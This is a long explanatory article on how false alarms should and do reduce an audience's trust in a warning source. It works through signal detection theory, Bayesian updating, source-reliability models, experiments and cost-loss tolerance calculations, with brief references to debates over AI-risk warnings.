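# How False Alarms Erode a Warning Source's Credibility: Formal Models, Experiments and the Record of AI Warnings

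## What does a false alarm tell an audience?

The phrase "to cry wolf" comes from a Greek fable. In Aesop's *The Boy Who Cried 'Wolf'*, a lonely shepherd boy shouts "Wolf" so that the villagers will come out to him. They come, and they come again when he repeats the trick a few days later. When a real wolf gets among the sheep, he shouts even louder, but nobody comes and the wolf eats its fill. The village's wise man concludes that nobody believes a liar, even when he is telling the truth.

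A false alarm is a warning whose event does not happen within the period the warning covered. A source can raise one without lying, as weather services routinely do. Critics now accuse people who warn about artificial intelligence of raising false alarms too; the title of Jones (2026), *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, alludes to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. After each false alarm, the audience has to decide how much notice to take of the next warning. If it responds less because of earlier false alarms, that drop is the cry-wolf effect. A model is needed to determine whether responding less is a mistake.

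The model has a hazard that either comes or does not in any given period, and a warner who sees a noisy signal of it, such as rustling in the bushes that may be a wolf or the wind. The audience chooses whether to protect itself, which takes money or effort, and later sees whether the hazard came. Aesop's boy fits this model except for the signal, because he had seen nothing and knew it. An honest warner is the easier case, so this section begins there and returns to the boy later.

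### Hits, false alarms and how to count them

The usual model of a warner comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) introduces the theory with an observer who places the evidence on a single scale. Evidence tends to be stronger when the hazard is coming than when it isn't, but the two ranges overlap, so some quiet periods look worse than some dangerous ones. The observer therefore picks a point on the scale, called the criterion or threshold, and warns whenever the evidence exceeds it. There are four possible outcomes: a hit (a warning followed by the event), a miss (an event without a warning), a false alarm (a warning without an event) and a correct rejection (no warning and no event).

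*Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, tabulates 2,803 tornado forecasts that the American meteorologist John Finley published in 1884. They comprised 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct rejections. Five measures can be calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Probability that the source warns, given that the hazard is coming | 28 of 51, or 55% |
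| False-alarm rate | Probability that the source warns, given that no hazard is coming | 72 of 2,752, or 2.6% |
| False-alarm ratio | Share of the source's warnings that turn out to be false alarms | 72 of 100, or 72% |
| Precision | Share of the source's warnings that come true; one minus the false-alarm ratio | 28 of 100, or 28% |
| Likelihood ratio | Hit rate divided by false-alarm rate | About 21 |

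The table omits plain accuracy because, when a hazard is rare, the score depends mostly on the days without one. Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio have the same numerator (72, for Finley) but different denominators. Even specialists often confuse them. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction in which researchers acknowledged making this mistake themselves, surveyed 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 and found that 10 used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave the "false alarm rate" of United States tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76. They meant the ratio, so about one warning in four came true.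 A reader who took the figure for the rate in the table would think that forecasters issued warnings on about three quarters of the occasions when no tornado occurred.

### What a warning does to the odds

Bayes' rule is the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hazard are the probability that it comes divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

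odds after a warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Finley's counts confirm this. Before any forecast, the odds of a tornado were 51 to 2,752. Multiplying them by 21, the likelihood ratio of his warnings, gives odds of 28 to 72, which matches his record of 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms. Silence also has a likelihood ratio, the chance of silence when the hazard is coming divided by the chance of silence when it isn't, and it lowers the odds.

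A source's credibility is how far its next warning moves the audience's belief. It is measured by the likelihood ratio that the audience assigns to the source, which may differ from the source's actual ratio.

Suppose a hazard occurs in 1% of periods, and a source has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18, so a warning raises the odds of the hazard from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 10,000 periods, the hazard occurs 100 times, and the source warns of 90 of those. It also warns by mistake in 495 of the other 9,900 periods. Of the 585 warnings, 495, or about 85%, are false alarms.

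This is a good source. It catches nine hazards in ten, and the hazard is about fifteen times as likely after a warning as in an average period. When it gives no warning, the hazard follows only 10 times in 9,415, or roughly one in a thousand. It produces many false alarms because quiet periods outnumber dangerous ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate in quiet periods leads to many errors. If the hazard came in half of all periods, a source with the same skill would have a false-alarm ratio of about 5%. An audience that judges a source by its false-alarm ratio alone is partly judging how rare the hazard is.

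An audience that already knows these rates learns nothing about the source from one more false alarm, because it expected about 85 of every hundred warnings to be false. An audience can learn about the source from a false alarm only when it is unsure of the rates and has to estimate them from the record.

### When a warning is worth obeying

Whether an audience should act on a 15% probability depends on the cost of protection, C, and the loss that protection prevents, L. An audience that protects itself pays C whether or not the hazard occurs. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability of the hazard. Protection is therefore worth its cost when p exceeds C divided by L, the cost-loss threshold. This rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss; if it prevents only part, L is that part.

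*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this reasoning to the fable using dollar values. Responding to an alarm takes six villagers away from an hour's work at $10 an hour, so the cost, C, is $60. The wolf would take about three sheep worth $200 each, so the loss, L, is $600. The village should therefore turn out whenever the chance of a wolf is above C/L, or 10%.

If those villagers had the source with the 90% hit rate and the 5% false-alarm rate, each warning would mean a 15% chance of a wolf. That is above the 10% threshold, so they should run up the hill every time, even though about 85% of the trips would be wasted. The total expense supports this. CAWCR calculates it as C for each hit and each false alarm, plus L for each miss. Over 10,000 periods, responding to the 585 warnings is equivalent to suffering 58.5 wolf attacks, and the 10 misses bring the total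 to 68.5. Villagers who ignored the source would suffer all 100 attacks, and guarding the flock in every period would be equivalent to suffering 1,000.

Other audiences should treat the same warnings differently. Someone with a threshold of 20% should ignore them, because 15% is too low. If the threshold is one in ten thousand, they should protect themselves even when the source is silent, because the risk is then still about one in a thousand. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* reaches the same result for software that detects computer break-ins, where the best decision may be to ignore an alarm or to act without one. Ignoring a warning therefore doesn't prove that an audience has stopped believing the source, since it may believe the source entirely and still have too little at stake to act. In the general formula in *Predictability and economic value*, the value of a forecast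 likewise depends on the particular user's cost-loss ratio, as well as on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the frequency of the event.

A low threshold also justifies many false alarms. Roulston and Smith note that a shepherd who honestly applied the 10% rule could be wrong up to 90% of the time, whereas the villagers in the fable stopped responding when about 67% of the cries (two out of three) had been false. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies the same reasoning to the body's defences, such as panic, pain and vomiting. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever a noise has more than a 1% chance of being a lion. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms, and that these are normal.

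That last figure is a maximum, reached only if every noise is right at the threshold, and some noises will sound much more like a lion than that. Roulston and Smith note that if forecast probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between zero and one, a forecaster who warns at everything above 10% will find that 45% of the warnings are false alarms, half the maximum. The more often the evidence is strong, the further a sensible warner's false alarm rate will be below the maximum.

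### Three ways to be wrong 95% of the time

A warner may raise false alarms because its information is poor, because it has good information but deliberately sets a low threshold for warning, or because it has something to gain from alarming people. The false-alarm ratio cannot distinguish between these cases. Three hypothetical warners illustrate this, again with a hazard that occurs in 1% of periods.

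| Warner | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | False-alarm ratio | Chance of the hazard after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly informed | 50% | 10% | 5 | 95% | About 1 in 180 |
| Well informed, low threshold | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 95% | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Lonely shepherd | 100% | 20% | 5 | 95% | None |

A warning from any of them raises the probability from 1% to about 5%, so villagers with a threshold of 10% should stay at home in all three cases. That does not settle what they should conclude about the warner.

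The poorly informed warner's alarms and silence both deserve little weight. It misses half of the hazards, so its silence is weak evidence of safety. If it were more careful about raising alarms, it would raise fewer false ones but miss more hazards. To avoid that tradeoff, it needs better evidence. Nesse argues, in terms of signal detection, that better information makes the signal easier to tell from the noise, so false alarms fall without any loss of safety.

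The well-informed warner's false alarms come from where it chooses to set its threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) distinguishes an observer's sensitivity, which is how well it can tell signal from noise, from its criterion, which it can shift to suit the payoffs. In the simplest version of the theory, with two bell curves of equal width, the low-threshold warner in the table has very nearly the same sensitivity as the source with the 90% hit rate and the 5% false-alarm rate. It just warns on weaker evidence. There can be very good reasons to do so. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019) recommends a very low alert threshold for users who can easily tolerate false alerts, even if it produces many of them.

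The villagers should ask how strong such a warner's evidence was each time, rather than dismiss the warner as incompetent. If the warner marked the alarms that rest on strong evidence, those alone would have a likelihood ratio of about 18, and the villagers would have reason to run again. Spartz (2022), in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, imagines a boy who states his probability and villagers who still call him an alarmist when no wolf appears, as though he had promised one. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which nobody considers a mistake just because the house didn't burn down. She adds that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as readily to the next warning, but she cites no study for this claim.

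The remaining case is Aesop's boy, who shouts for company. Roulston and Smith ask whether tradition has been too hard on him, but they defend him by treating him as the honest shepherd with a low threshold. If the boy always shouts when there is a wolf, and also on one quiet day in five, his record is almost the same as that shepherd's, and counting hits and false alarms would not tell them apart. They differ in what prompts a false alarm, which is a rustle for the honest shepherd and loneliness for the boy.

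An audience that suspects a motive should therefore ask what the warner stood to gain each time, a question that doesn't apply to a faulty instrument. People are now asking it about AI. According to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, the investor Michael Burry calls the developers' push to slow AI development "self-serving" and argues that their warnings are also good for business. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* answers that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Both sides assume that a warning counts for more when the warner has nothing to gain by it. The villagers could have used the same test and responded if the boy cried "Wolf" on a day when he already had company.

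## How should an audience learn a source's hit rate and false-alarm rate?

An audience that knows its source's hit rate and false-alarm rate can calculate how much the next warning should raise its estimate of the risk. Most audiences know neither rate and have only a record of what the source said and what happened afterwards. If the source is new or the hazard has never occurred, they may not even have that.

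### Learning from outcomes

Statisticians often estimate an unknown rate with the beta-Bernoulli model. In each period the source either warns or stays silent, and an event with two possible results is called a Bernoulli trial. The audience doesn't know the chance of a warning, so it spreads its belief over every value from 0% to 100%, using a curve called a beta distribution. The curve's shape depends on two numbers, α and β, which act as running counts of warnings and silences. The audience's estimate of the rate is the curve's mean, α / (α + β).

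The hit rate and the false-alarm rate concern different periods, so the audience keeps a separate curve for each:

1. Start both curves at α = 1 and β = 1. This is the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely and has a mean of 50%.
2. At the end of each period, check whether the hazard came.
3. If it came, update only the hit-rate curve, adding one to α for a hit or one to β for a miss.
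4. If it didn't come, update only the false-alarm curve, adding one to α for a false alarm or one to β for a correct silence.
5. Divide the mean of the hit-rate curve by the mean of the false-alarm curve. The result is the likelihood ratio that the audience should assign to the next warning.

Suppose the source raises 5 false alarms in 100 periods without a hazard and stays silent in the other 95. The false-alarm curve now has α = 6 and β = 96, so the estimated false-alarm rate is 6/102, or about 5.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Another false alarm would raise the estimate to 6.8%, and 16 correct silences in a row would bring it back to 5.9%. The number of false alarms an audience should tolerate also depends on the stakes, but each one raises the estimated rate by less as the record grows.

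The hit-rate curve hasn't moved, because no hazard has occurred. Its mean is still 50%, which gives the next warning a likelihood ratio of 8.5. If the source really has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the correct ratio is 18. Even a million quiet periods would raise the ratio only to about 10.

When a hazard comes in 1% of periods, the audience can expect to test the hit rate only once every 100 periods. A hit on that one test raises the estimated hit rate to 67%, for a likelihood ratio of 11, and a miss lowers it to 33%, for a ratio of 6. Ten hazards would take about 1,000 periods to arrive, and even if the source caught nine of them, the standard deviation of the estimate would still be about 10 points. Until then, the source's credibility depends heavily on what the audience assumed at the start. After 100 quiet periods, a villager who began with an estimated hit rate of 90%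 (α = 9, β = 1) gives the next warning a likelihood ratio of 15, while one who saw the same record but began with 10% (α = 1, β = 9) gives it a ratio of 1.7.

An audience can also misjudge a source by forgetting its correct silences, which are harder to notice than false alarms. Estimating the false-alarm rate requires counting both. If the villagers log the five false alarms and forget the 95 silences, their false-alarm curve has α = 6 and β = 1, and they estimate the false-alarm rate at 86%. Dividing the 50% hit rate by 86% gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which is below one, so they would take the next warning as a sign that they were safe. If there had been only ten quiet periods, five false alarms would be a bad record. The estimated false-alarm rate would be 50% and the likelihood ratio would be one, which makes a warning worthless.

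### Learning before the outcome is known

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, call this outcome-based learning. They contrast it with expectation-based learning, in which people compare what the source says with what they already believe. Their example is Anna, who thinks that vaccines don't cause autism and sees an acquaintance claim online that they do. She can't check the claim against an outcome, but it still seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less. If she had thought the acquaintance highly reliable, it also seems reasonable for her to raise her belief in the claim.

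There are two well-known models of this double revision. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that a source is either fully reliable, in which case it is always right, or fully unreliable, in which case it answers at random. A random source gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. If h is the audience's probability that the hazard is coming and r is its trust, meaning its probability that the source is reliable, then after a warning:

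new trust = h × r / (h × r + (1 − r) × a)

An improbable claim lowers an audience's trust in its source, even before anyone knows whether the claim is true. Suppose a hazard has a 1% probability, and the audience gives a one-third probability that the source is reliable and two-thirds that it warns at random, half the time. A reliable source would warn in 1% of periods and a random one in 50%, so a random source is 50 times as likely to warn. After one warning, the audience's trust falls from 33% to 1%.

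How a warning changes trust depends on a, the probability that an unreliable source, which warns at random, issues a warning in a given period. If a is only 5%, trust falls to 9%. If a is only 0.5%, trust rises to 50%, because a reliable source is then more likely to warn than an unreliable one. In general, a warning lowers trust when the hazard is less likely than a warning from an unreliable source.

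Bovens and Hartmann found that this suspicion can outweigh the evidence. This can happen when the audience hardly trusts an instrument that checks only weak signs of a hypothesis and would give many positive reports if it were unreliable. A positive report on a second sign can then leave the audience less confident in the hypothesis than it was after the first report.

The philosopher Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere developed a model in which a source's reliability can be anywhere from 0% (always wrong) to 100% (always right). A source at 50% is no better than a coin toss. Below that it is anti-reliable, so a listener should lean towards the opposite of what it claims. Vallinder and Olsson (2014) derive the model's rules in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*. The audience holds a distribution over possible reliabilities, like the beta curves above. A warning multiplies the odds of the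 hazard by M / (1 − M), where M is the mean of that distribution. Trust in the source rises if the audience already thought its claim more likely than not, and falls if the audience thought it less likely than not.

The table applies both models to one example. Each audience starts by assigning a 67% chance to the source's next report being right. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, this figure combines a one-third chance that the source is perfectly reliable with a two-thirds chance that it reports by coin toss. In Olsson's model, it is the mean of a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 1.

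| What the audience has learned | Bovens-Hartmann | Olsson |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 67% | 67% |
| The source warned of a 1% hazard; outcome unknown | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| The warning was a false alarm | 50% | 50% |
| A second warning was also a false alarm | 50% | 40% |
| One false alarm, then ten correct reports | 50% | 86% |

In both models, the audience's trust in the source falls almost as much after an improbable warning as after a proven false alarm, because the audience was already 99% sure that the warning was wrong. The models differ once the audience learns whether warnings were correct. A reliable source in the Bovens-Hartmann model never errs, so one false alarm proves that the source is random, and nothing it does later can restore trust. That is far too harsh for a sensible warner with a low threshold, who will routinely raise false alarms. In Olsson's model the source can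 regain trust, but trust can also fall below 50%, and the audience then treats the source's warnings as evidence of safety.

Olsson's version has a different weakness for rare hazards. To keep the model simple, Vallinder and Olsson assume that a source is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false. A warner's hit rate then equals one minus its false-alarm rate, so every correct silence also raises the estimated hit rate. A source that never warned of anything would look 99% reliable after 100 quiet periods. Judging Finley's tornado forecasts by plain accuracy was the same mistake, and keeping a separate curve for each rate avoids it.

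Merdes and colleagues point out that the two audiences also respond differently to contradictory reports. If a source answers yes, no and yes to the same question, the Bovens-Hartmann audience concludes that it is random and returns to its original belief. Olsson's audience can still regard the source as fairly reliable. But this difference depends on the Bovens-Hartmann audience considering all the reports together. It largely disappeared when Merdes and colleagues had both audiences update after each report and carry only the new figures forward.

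They tested those step-by-step versions by simulation, building on *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018), which compared outcome-based and expectation-based learning. Each simulated audience received ten reports on one claim. The researchers varied the source's true reliability and how often such claims were true, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. When the audiences began with no idea how common true claims were, both models gave almost the same accuracy, and neither did much better than an audience that never revised its trust. No audience learned to recognise a source that always reported the opposite of the truth, because an audience that begins by trusting such a source can't distinguish it from one that always tells the truth.

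Knowing how often such claims were true helped Olsson's audience estimate the source's reliability. But when events were very rare or very common, both updating audiences relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored the reports. If the source was also highly reliable, Olsson's audience was less accurate than the audience with fixed trust. A reliable source that warns of a rare hazard meets both conditions, so an audience should be slow to judge it by how surprising its warnings are.

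### Do people judge sources this way?

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments on this question. In the first, 99 people, mostly recruited through Lund University e-mail lists, rated how convincing six claims were from 0 to 10, then learned who had made each claim and rated it again. For example, the claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72.

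A second group of 131 people instead rated how reliable the speakers were, before and after reading their claims. An expected claim raised a speaker's perceived reliability by 0.45 points, while an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments with 79 people each on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Three of the four effects appeared again, but the fall in reliability after an unexpected claim shrank to 0.2 points, with a 95% interval running from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. Part of the reason may be that the "unexpected" claims surprised the Mechanical Turk participants less. They gave these claims an average initial rating of 4.31 out of 10, against 2.96 in the Lund sample.

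In the last experiment, which made no mention of reliability, 416 people read that a speaker had made an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a second, neutral claim by the same speaker. Those who had first read an expected claim found the second one 0.64 points more convincing. Of the five experiments, this one is closest to a warner's situation, because the first message changed the effect of the next one without any outcome in between.

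Collins and colleagues read the fall in belief after hearing from an unreliable speaker as support for Olsson's model, since a merely random source should leave belief unchanged. But participants may instead have partly believed the bare claim when they first read it, as people usually do with a statement in print, and then believed it less on learning that it came from a drug addict. Participants also did not have to pay for protection or risk a loss, so the experiments show how people rate imaginary speakers rather than how they respond to alarms.

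### When disbelief is a good reason for distrust

An audience can reasonably trust a source less for making an improbable claim when the audience has good independent evidence that the claim is improbable and reason to think that bad sources often make such claims. Both conditions hold for someone who says that the Earth is flat, and for a stranger who predicts a tornado every day in a town with a long weather record.

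The inference is much weaker when the low probability is itself in dispute. Suppose two people give a source the same 67% chance of being right, as in the Olsson column of the table, but one puts the hazard at 1% and the other at 60%. After a single warning, the first person's trust falls to about 50% and the second's rises to 69%. The likelihood ratio that the first assigns to another warning drops from 2 to 1.02, so a second warning would hardly move them. If 1% was a mistake, the person who most needs correcting has just stopped listening. (What an unreliable warner implies about the danger itself is a separate problem.)

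Hearing a source repeat a claim can push people's beliefs further apart. In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, Olsson (2020) simulates John, who gives a claim a probability of 25%, and Mary, who gives it 75%. Both initially think the source is probably no more reliable than a coin flip, and the source then keeps asserting the claim. Mary finds the claim plausible, so she begins to trust the source. John finds it implausible, so he begins to distrust the source and then takes each repetition as evidence against the claim. After 20 steps, Mary is almost certain the claim is true and John is almost certain it is false.

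Olsson argues that neither John nor Mary is irrational, because each follows Bayes' rule from their own starting point. He writes that a critic would have to reject either expectation-based learning or the idea that a source may be systematically wrong. Vallinder and Olsson concede that it isn't plausible to keep counting the same bare assertion, and suggest treating each message as a new reason. If a warner only repeats an old reason, John and Mary should both have stopped updating after the first message.

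Other models produce such splits. Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that views about a source can polarise beliefs even when people's prior opinions of the claim don't affect how they process the evidence. In the model in Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026), filtering information by its source splits a population into two camps that disagree on almost everything. Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, argue that people overestimate how much they can learn when they are unsure of both the claim and the expert. Their theory predicts that first impressions of credibility last a long time and that too little trust is hard to undo.

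An improbable warning could mean that the hazard is coming and the source is good, or that no hazard is coming and the source is poor. Merdes and colleagues point out that an audience that stores separate estimates for the hazard and the source loses the link between them, so its conclusions depend on the order in which the messages arrived. Keeping the link removes that problem, but the audience's initial trust in the source then affects its belief in the claim however many reports it receives, so it never really learns whom to believe.

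An audience can provisionally lower its trust in a source when it hears an improbable warning, as long as it replaces this adjustment with the actual result once the period ends. If the hazard comes, the source should get full credit for a hit. If it doesn't, the audience should count one false alarm in total, subtracting only what the provisional adjustment left out. Subtracting the full amount again would lower the source in the table to 40% instead of 50%, and the audience would start treating its warnings as evidence against the hazard.

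### Sources that change

All of these calculations assume that the source's quality stays the same, which Vallinder and Olsson acknowledge is a simplification. Real warning sources replace instruments, hire new staff and learn from their mistakes, so a false alarm from before such a change is weaker evidence about the source's current quality.

An audience can allow for changes in a source by giving old periods less weight. Suppose a source raised 20 false alarms in 100 quiet periods, then bought a better instrument and raised one in the next 50. With a uniform prior and full weight on the old record, the estimated false-alarm rate is 14.5%. If each old period counts as half a period, the estimate is 11.8%, and if each counts as a tenth, it is 6.5%. Ignoring the old record gives 3.8%. The right weight depends on how similar the source is to what it was before, which the audience has to judge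 from what changed.

The audience should discount the old silences as much as the old false alarms. If it gives the old false alarms a tenth of their weight but counts all 80 old silences in full, its estimate falls to 3.0%, which is lower than the new instrument's own record supports.

Discounting old periods at a steady rate is convenient when nobody knows the date of a change, but it works badly for estimating the hit rate. If the audience multiplies its past counts by 0.99 after each period, its record never amounts to more than 100 periods of data. If hazards occur in 1% of periods, that record contains about one hazard, so the estimated hit rate will usually stay close to its prior however long the source has been at work. It is better to discount the record when a known change occurs, such as the introduction of a new instrument, and to discount old hits and misses more slowly if there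 is no sign that the source's ability to detect hazards has changed.

A source may also have lowered its false-alarm rate by raising its threshold for warning rather than by getting better evidence, in which case it will miss more hazards. An audience that sees only quiet periods would notice the drop in false alarms at once, but might wait hundreds of periods for the first extra miss.

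## How many unfulfilled warnings should a rational audience tolerate?

An audience should stop responding to a source when the probability that the next warning will come true falls below the audience's cost-loss threshold. False alarms lower that probability, so enough of them in a row will usually make ignoring the next warning the better choice. The required number is easy to calculate if the audience believes the source must be one of two types.

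### The two-type model

Suppose a good source's warnings come true with probability g and a poor source's with probability b. Both figures are precisions, so the model counts only warnings and their outcomes and ignores quiet periods. A good source's warning is a false alarm with probability 1 − g, and a poor source's with probability 1 − b. Each false alarm therefore changes the audience's odds as follows:

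odds that the source is good = odds before the false alarm × (1 − g) / (1 − b)

If r is the audience's trust, meaning its probability that the source is good, then:

probability that the next warning comes true = r × g + (1 − r) × b

The audience protects itself while this average is above its threshold, t. It therefore stops once the odds that the source is good fall below (t − b) / (g − t).

Suppose an audience acts on a warning only if it has at least a 1% chance of coming true. The audience believes that a good source is right 10% of the time and a poor one 0.1% of the time, and it starts with even odds that this source is good. The first warning then has a 5.05% chance of coming true. Each false alarm multiplies the odds that the source is good by about 0.90, and the audience stops responding when those odds fall below 1 to 10. After 10 false alarms in a row, the next warning has a 2.7%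 chance of coming true. After 22 the chance is still just above 1%, but after 23 it is 0.92%, so the audience ignores the next warning.

After 23 false alarms, the audience still sees an 8% chance that the source is good. But even a good source's warnings are right only one time in ten, so the next warning is too unlikely to be right to justify the cost of responding. Ignoring it may be a mistake, since a good source has about a 9% chance of starting with 23 false alarms. The 23 wasted responses have together cost 23% of one loss.

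If a good source is right 50% of the time, the same audience stops after 6 false alarms. The first warning has a 25% chance of coming true, far higher than before, but each false alarm now halves the odds that the source is good. A false alarm is much more surprising from a source that is supposed to be right half the time than from one that is right only one time in ten, so it is stronger evidence against the source. At 90%, the audience should stop after only two. A source that claims more precision therefore loses credibility faster, provided the audience uses the claimed precision as g.

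Sources that claim very low accuracy are an exception. One that claims to be right only 2% of the time starts at 1.05%, so close to the threshold that 6 false alarms are enough to lose the audience. With these priors and stakes, the audience tolerates the most false alarms, 31, from a source that claims to be right about 4% of the time.

Under the model, Aesop's villagers could have been right to stop responding to the shepherd. Roulston and Smith suggest that the villagers had not done a cost-benefit analysis, because a 10% threshold for acting can justify up to 90% false alarms. That argument assumes the shepherd's probabilities are known to be sound, which the villagers could not assume. Suppose they thought the shepherd was equally likely to be good or poor, and that a good shepherd's cry was right 60% of the time and a poor one's 0.1%. With the same 10% threshold, they should have stopped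 responding after the second false alarm.

### How the number moves with trust and stakes

The table varies one value at a time and holds b at 0.1%. The last two columns give the number of consecutive false alarms after which the audience should stop heeding the warnings.

| Case | Initial trust | Cost of protection | Loss prevented | Threshold | Good source right 10% of the time | Good source right 50% of the time |
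|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | $100 | $10,000 | 1% | 23 | 6 |
| Less trust | 20% | $100 | $10,000 | 1% | 9 | 4 |
| More trust | 80% | $100 | $10,000 | 1% | 36 | 8 |
| Dearer protection | 50% | $500 | $10,000 | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| Larger loss | 50% | $100 | $50,000 | 0.2% | 44 | 9 |
| Much larger loss | 50% | $100 | $100,000 | 0.1% | No limit | No limit |

When protection costs $500, the source that is right 10% of the time starts barely above the threshold, and the audience stops responding after one false alarm. The audience now tolerates more false alarms from the more precise source, because that source starts with a probability of 25%.

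The tolerance number is also lower when protection sometimes fails. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models a game in which a person leaves only if the probability of a threat is at least the cost of leaving divided by the product of the damage and the chance that leaving helps. If leaving helps half the time, the threshold rises from 1% to 2%, and the starting audience should stop responding after 14 false alarms instead of 23.

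### When no number is enough

In the last row of the table, even a poor source's warning has a 0.1% probability of coming true, equal to the threshold. The averaged probability stays slightly above that however long the run of false alarms, so the audience should never stop responding. Even if it becomes certain that the source is poor, it should still respond, because a poor source's warning meets the threshold. At the other extreme, if the threshold is above g, the audience should ignore even the first warning from a source it trusts completely.

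The Warning Compliance Model comes close to the unlimited case. *Optimal Evacuation-Decisions Facing the Trade-Off between Early-Warning Precision, Evacuation-Cost and Trust* (Wiens, Mahdavian and colleagues, 2020) models a seaside town with a coastal zone and an inland zone. A forecasting service warns of either a coastal flood or a flood of the whole town. Everyone knows the service's error rates and applies Bayes' rule. The local government then advises each zone whether to leave, but it can't force anyone to follow the advice.

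In the model, the probability of a coastal flood is 0.0055% a day. No flood follows the lower-level warning in 99.8% of cases, but coastal residents still evacuate. An unnecessary evacuation costs each of them about €2,820 for moving out, disruption and moving back, while the model values the damage from being caught in a flood at €5 million. If residents think a flood has an even chance of harming them, they evacuate when its probability exceeds about 0.13%, allowing for traffic jams. After the warning, the probability is nearly 0.18%. At the model's daily rates, residents would evacuate five or six times a year, and a correctly forecast flood would occur roughly once in 90 years.

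In the model, trust is the weight that residents give to the government's judgement of how badly a flood would hurt them, rather than their own. With a weight of 0.3, advice to leave lowers the coastal threshold to about 0.10%, and advice to stay raises it to about 0.19%. The flood probability lies between the two, so coastal residents follow whichever advice they get. Wiens and colleagues call this range the zone of compliance. Inland residents fall outside it and stay at home even after the highest warning, because that warning gives them a flood probability of 0.07% and complete trust would lower their threshold only to 0.11%.

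This trust never changes, and residents already know the forecaster's error rates, so they respond to the hundredth false alarm as they did to the first. The two-type model allows residents to doubt whether the forecasts are any good. Suppose the coastal residents think there is a 10% chance that the forecasts are worthless, meaning that a flood is no more likely after a warning than on any other day. They should then stop evacuating only after more than 600 false alarms in a row, which would take over a century to accumulate. If they think there is a 50% chance that the forecasts are worthless, they shouldn't evacuate even once. In this example, residents' initial beliefs about the forecaster matter far more than the long run of false alarms. Wiens and colleagues acknowledge that perceptions of risk depend on history and suggest adding this to the model.

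### Rational discounting and bias

Discounting a source is rational when it follows from the audience's prior beliefs, the source's record and the stakes. Discounting it more or less than that is a bias. An audience with the starting beliefs in the table is too trusting if it still responds after 40 false alarms, because the next warning has only a 0.25% chance of coming true.

An audience that quits after one false alarm overreacts to it and ignores the rest of the record, since that alarm should have lowered its estimate only from 5.05% to 4.8%. An audience also errs if it ignores the stakes and gives up at the same point whether the loss is $10,000 or $50,000. In a laboratory test of a related choice, *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) asked people how much they would pay for warning signals with known error rates. When the hazard was unlikely, their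 offers did not fully adjust to the rising cost of false positives.

Failing to restore trust after a hit is the most harmful mistake in the starting case. A good source is 100 times as likely as a poor one to be right, so a hit multiplies the odds that the source is good by 100. If the warning after the 23rd false alarm comes true, trust rises from 8% to 90%, and the audience should tolerate another 44 false alarms before it stops responding again. The audience can learn of the hit only if it keeps watching the source after it has stopped responding to warnings.

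There is some reason to expect people to lose trust too quickly and regain it too slowly. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was to have come from each. People read too much into the card when the decks were nearly alike and too little when they were very different. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. A false alarm from a source that is right 10% of the time is a weak signal, comparable to a card from a deck with 53% of one suit, while a correct warning is a strong signal, comparable to a card from a deck with 99% of one suit. An audience that counted every false alarm double would stop responding after 12 false alarms instead of 23. However, people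 may respond to alarms differently than they do to cards.

Bias is hard to prove from behaviour alone. A villager who gives up after 9 false alarms and another who gives up after 36 may both be rational, if the first started with 20% trust and the second with 80%. To call either biased, an observer must know what that villager believed at the start or find behaviour that no starting belief explains, such as responding less after a warning comes true.

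### Three false calls in twelve months

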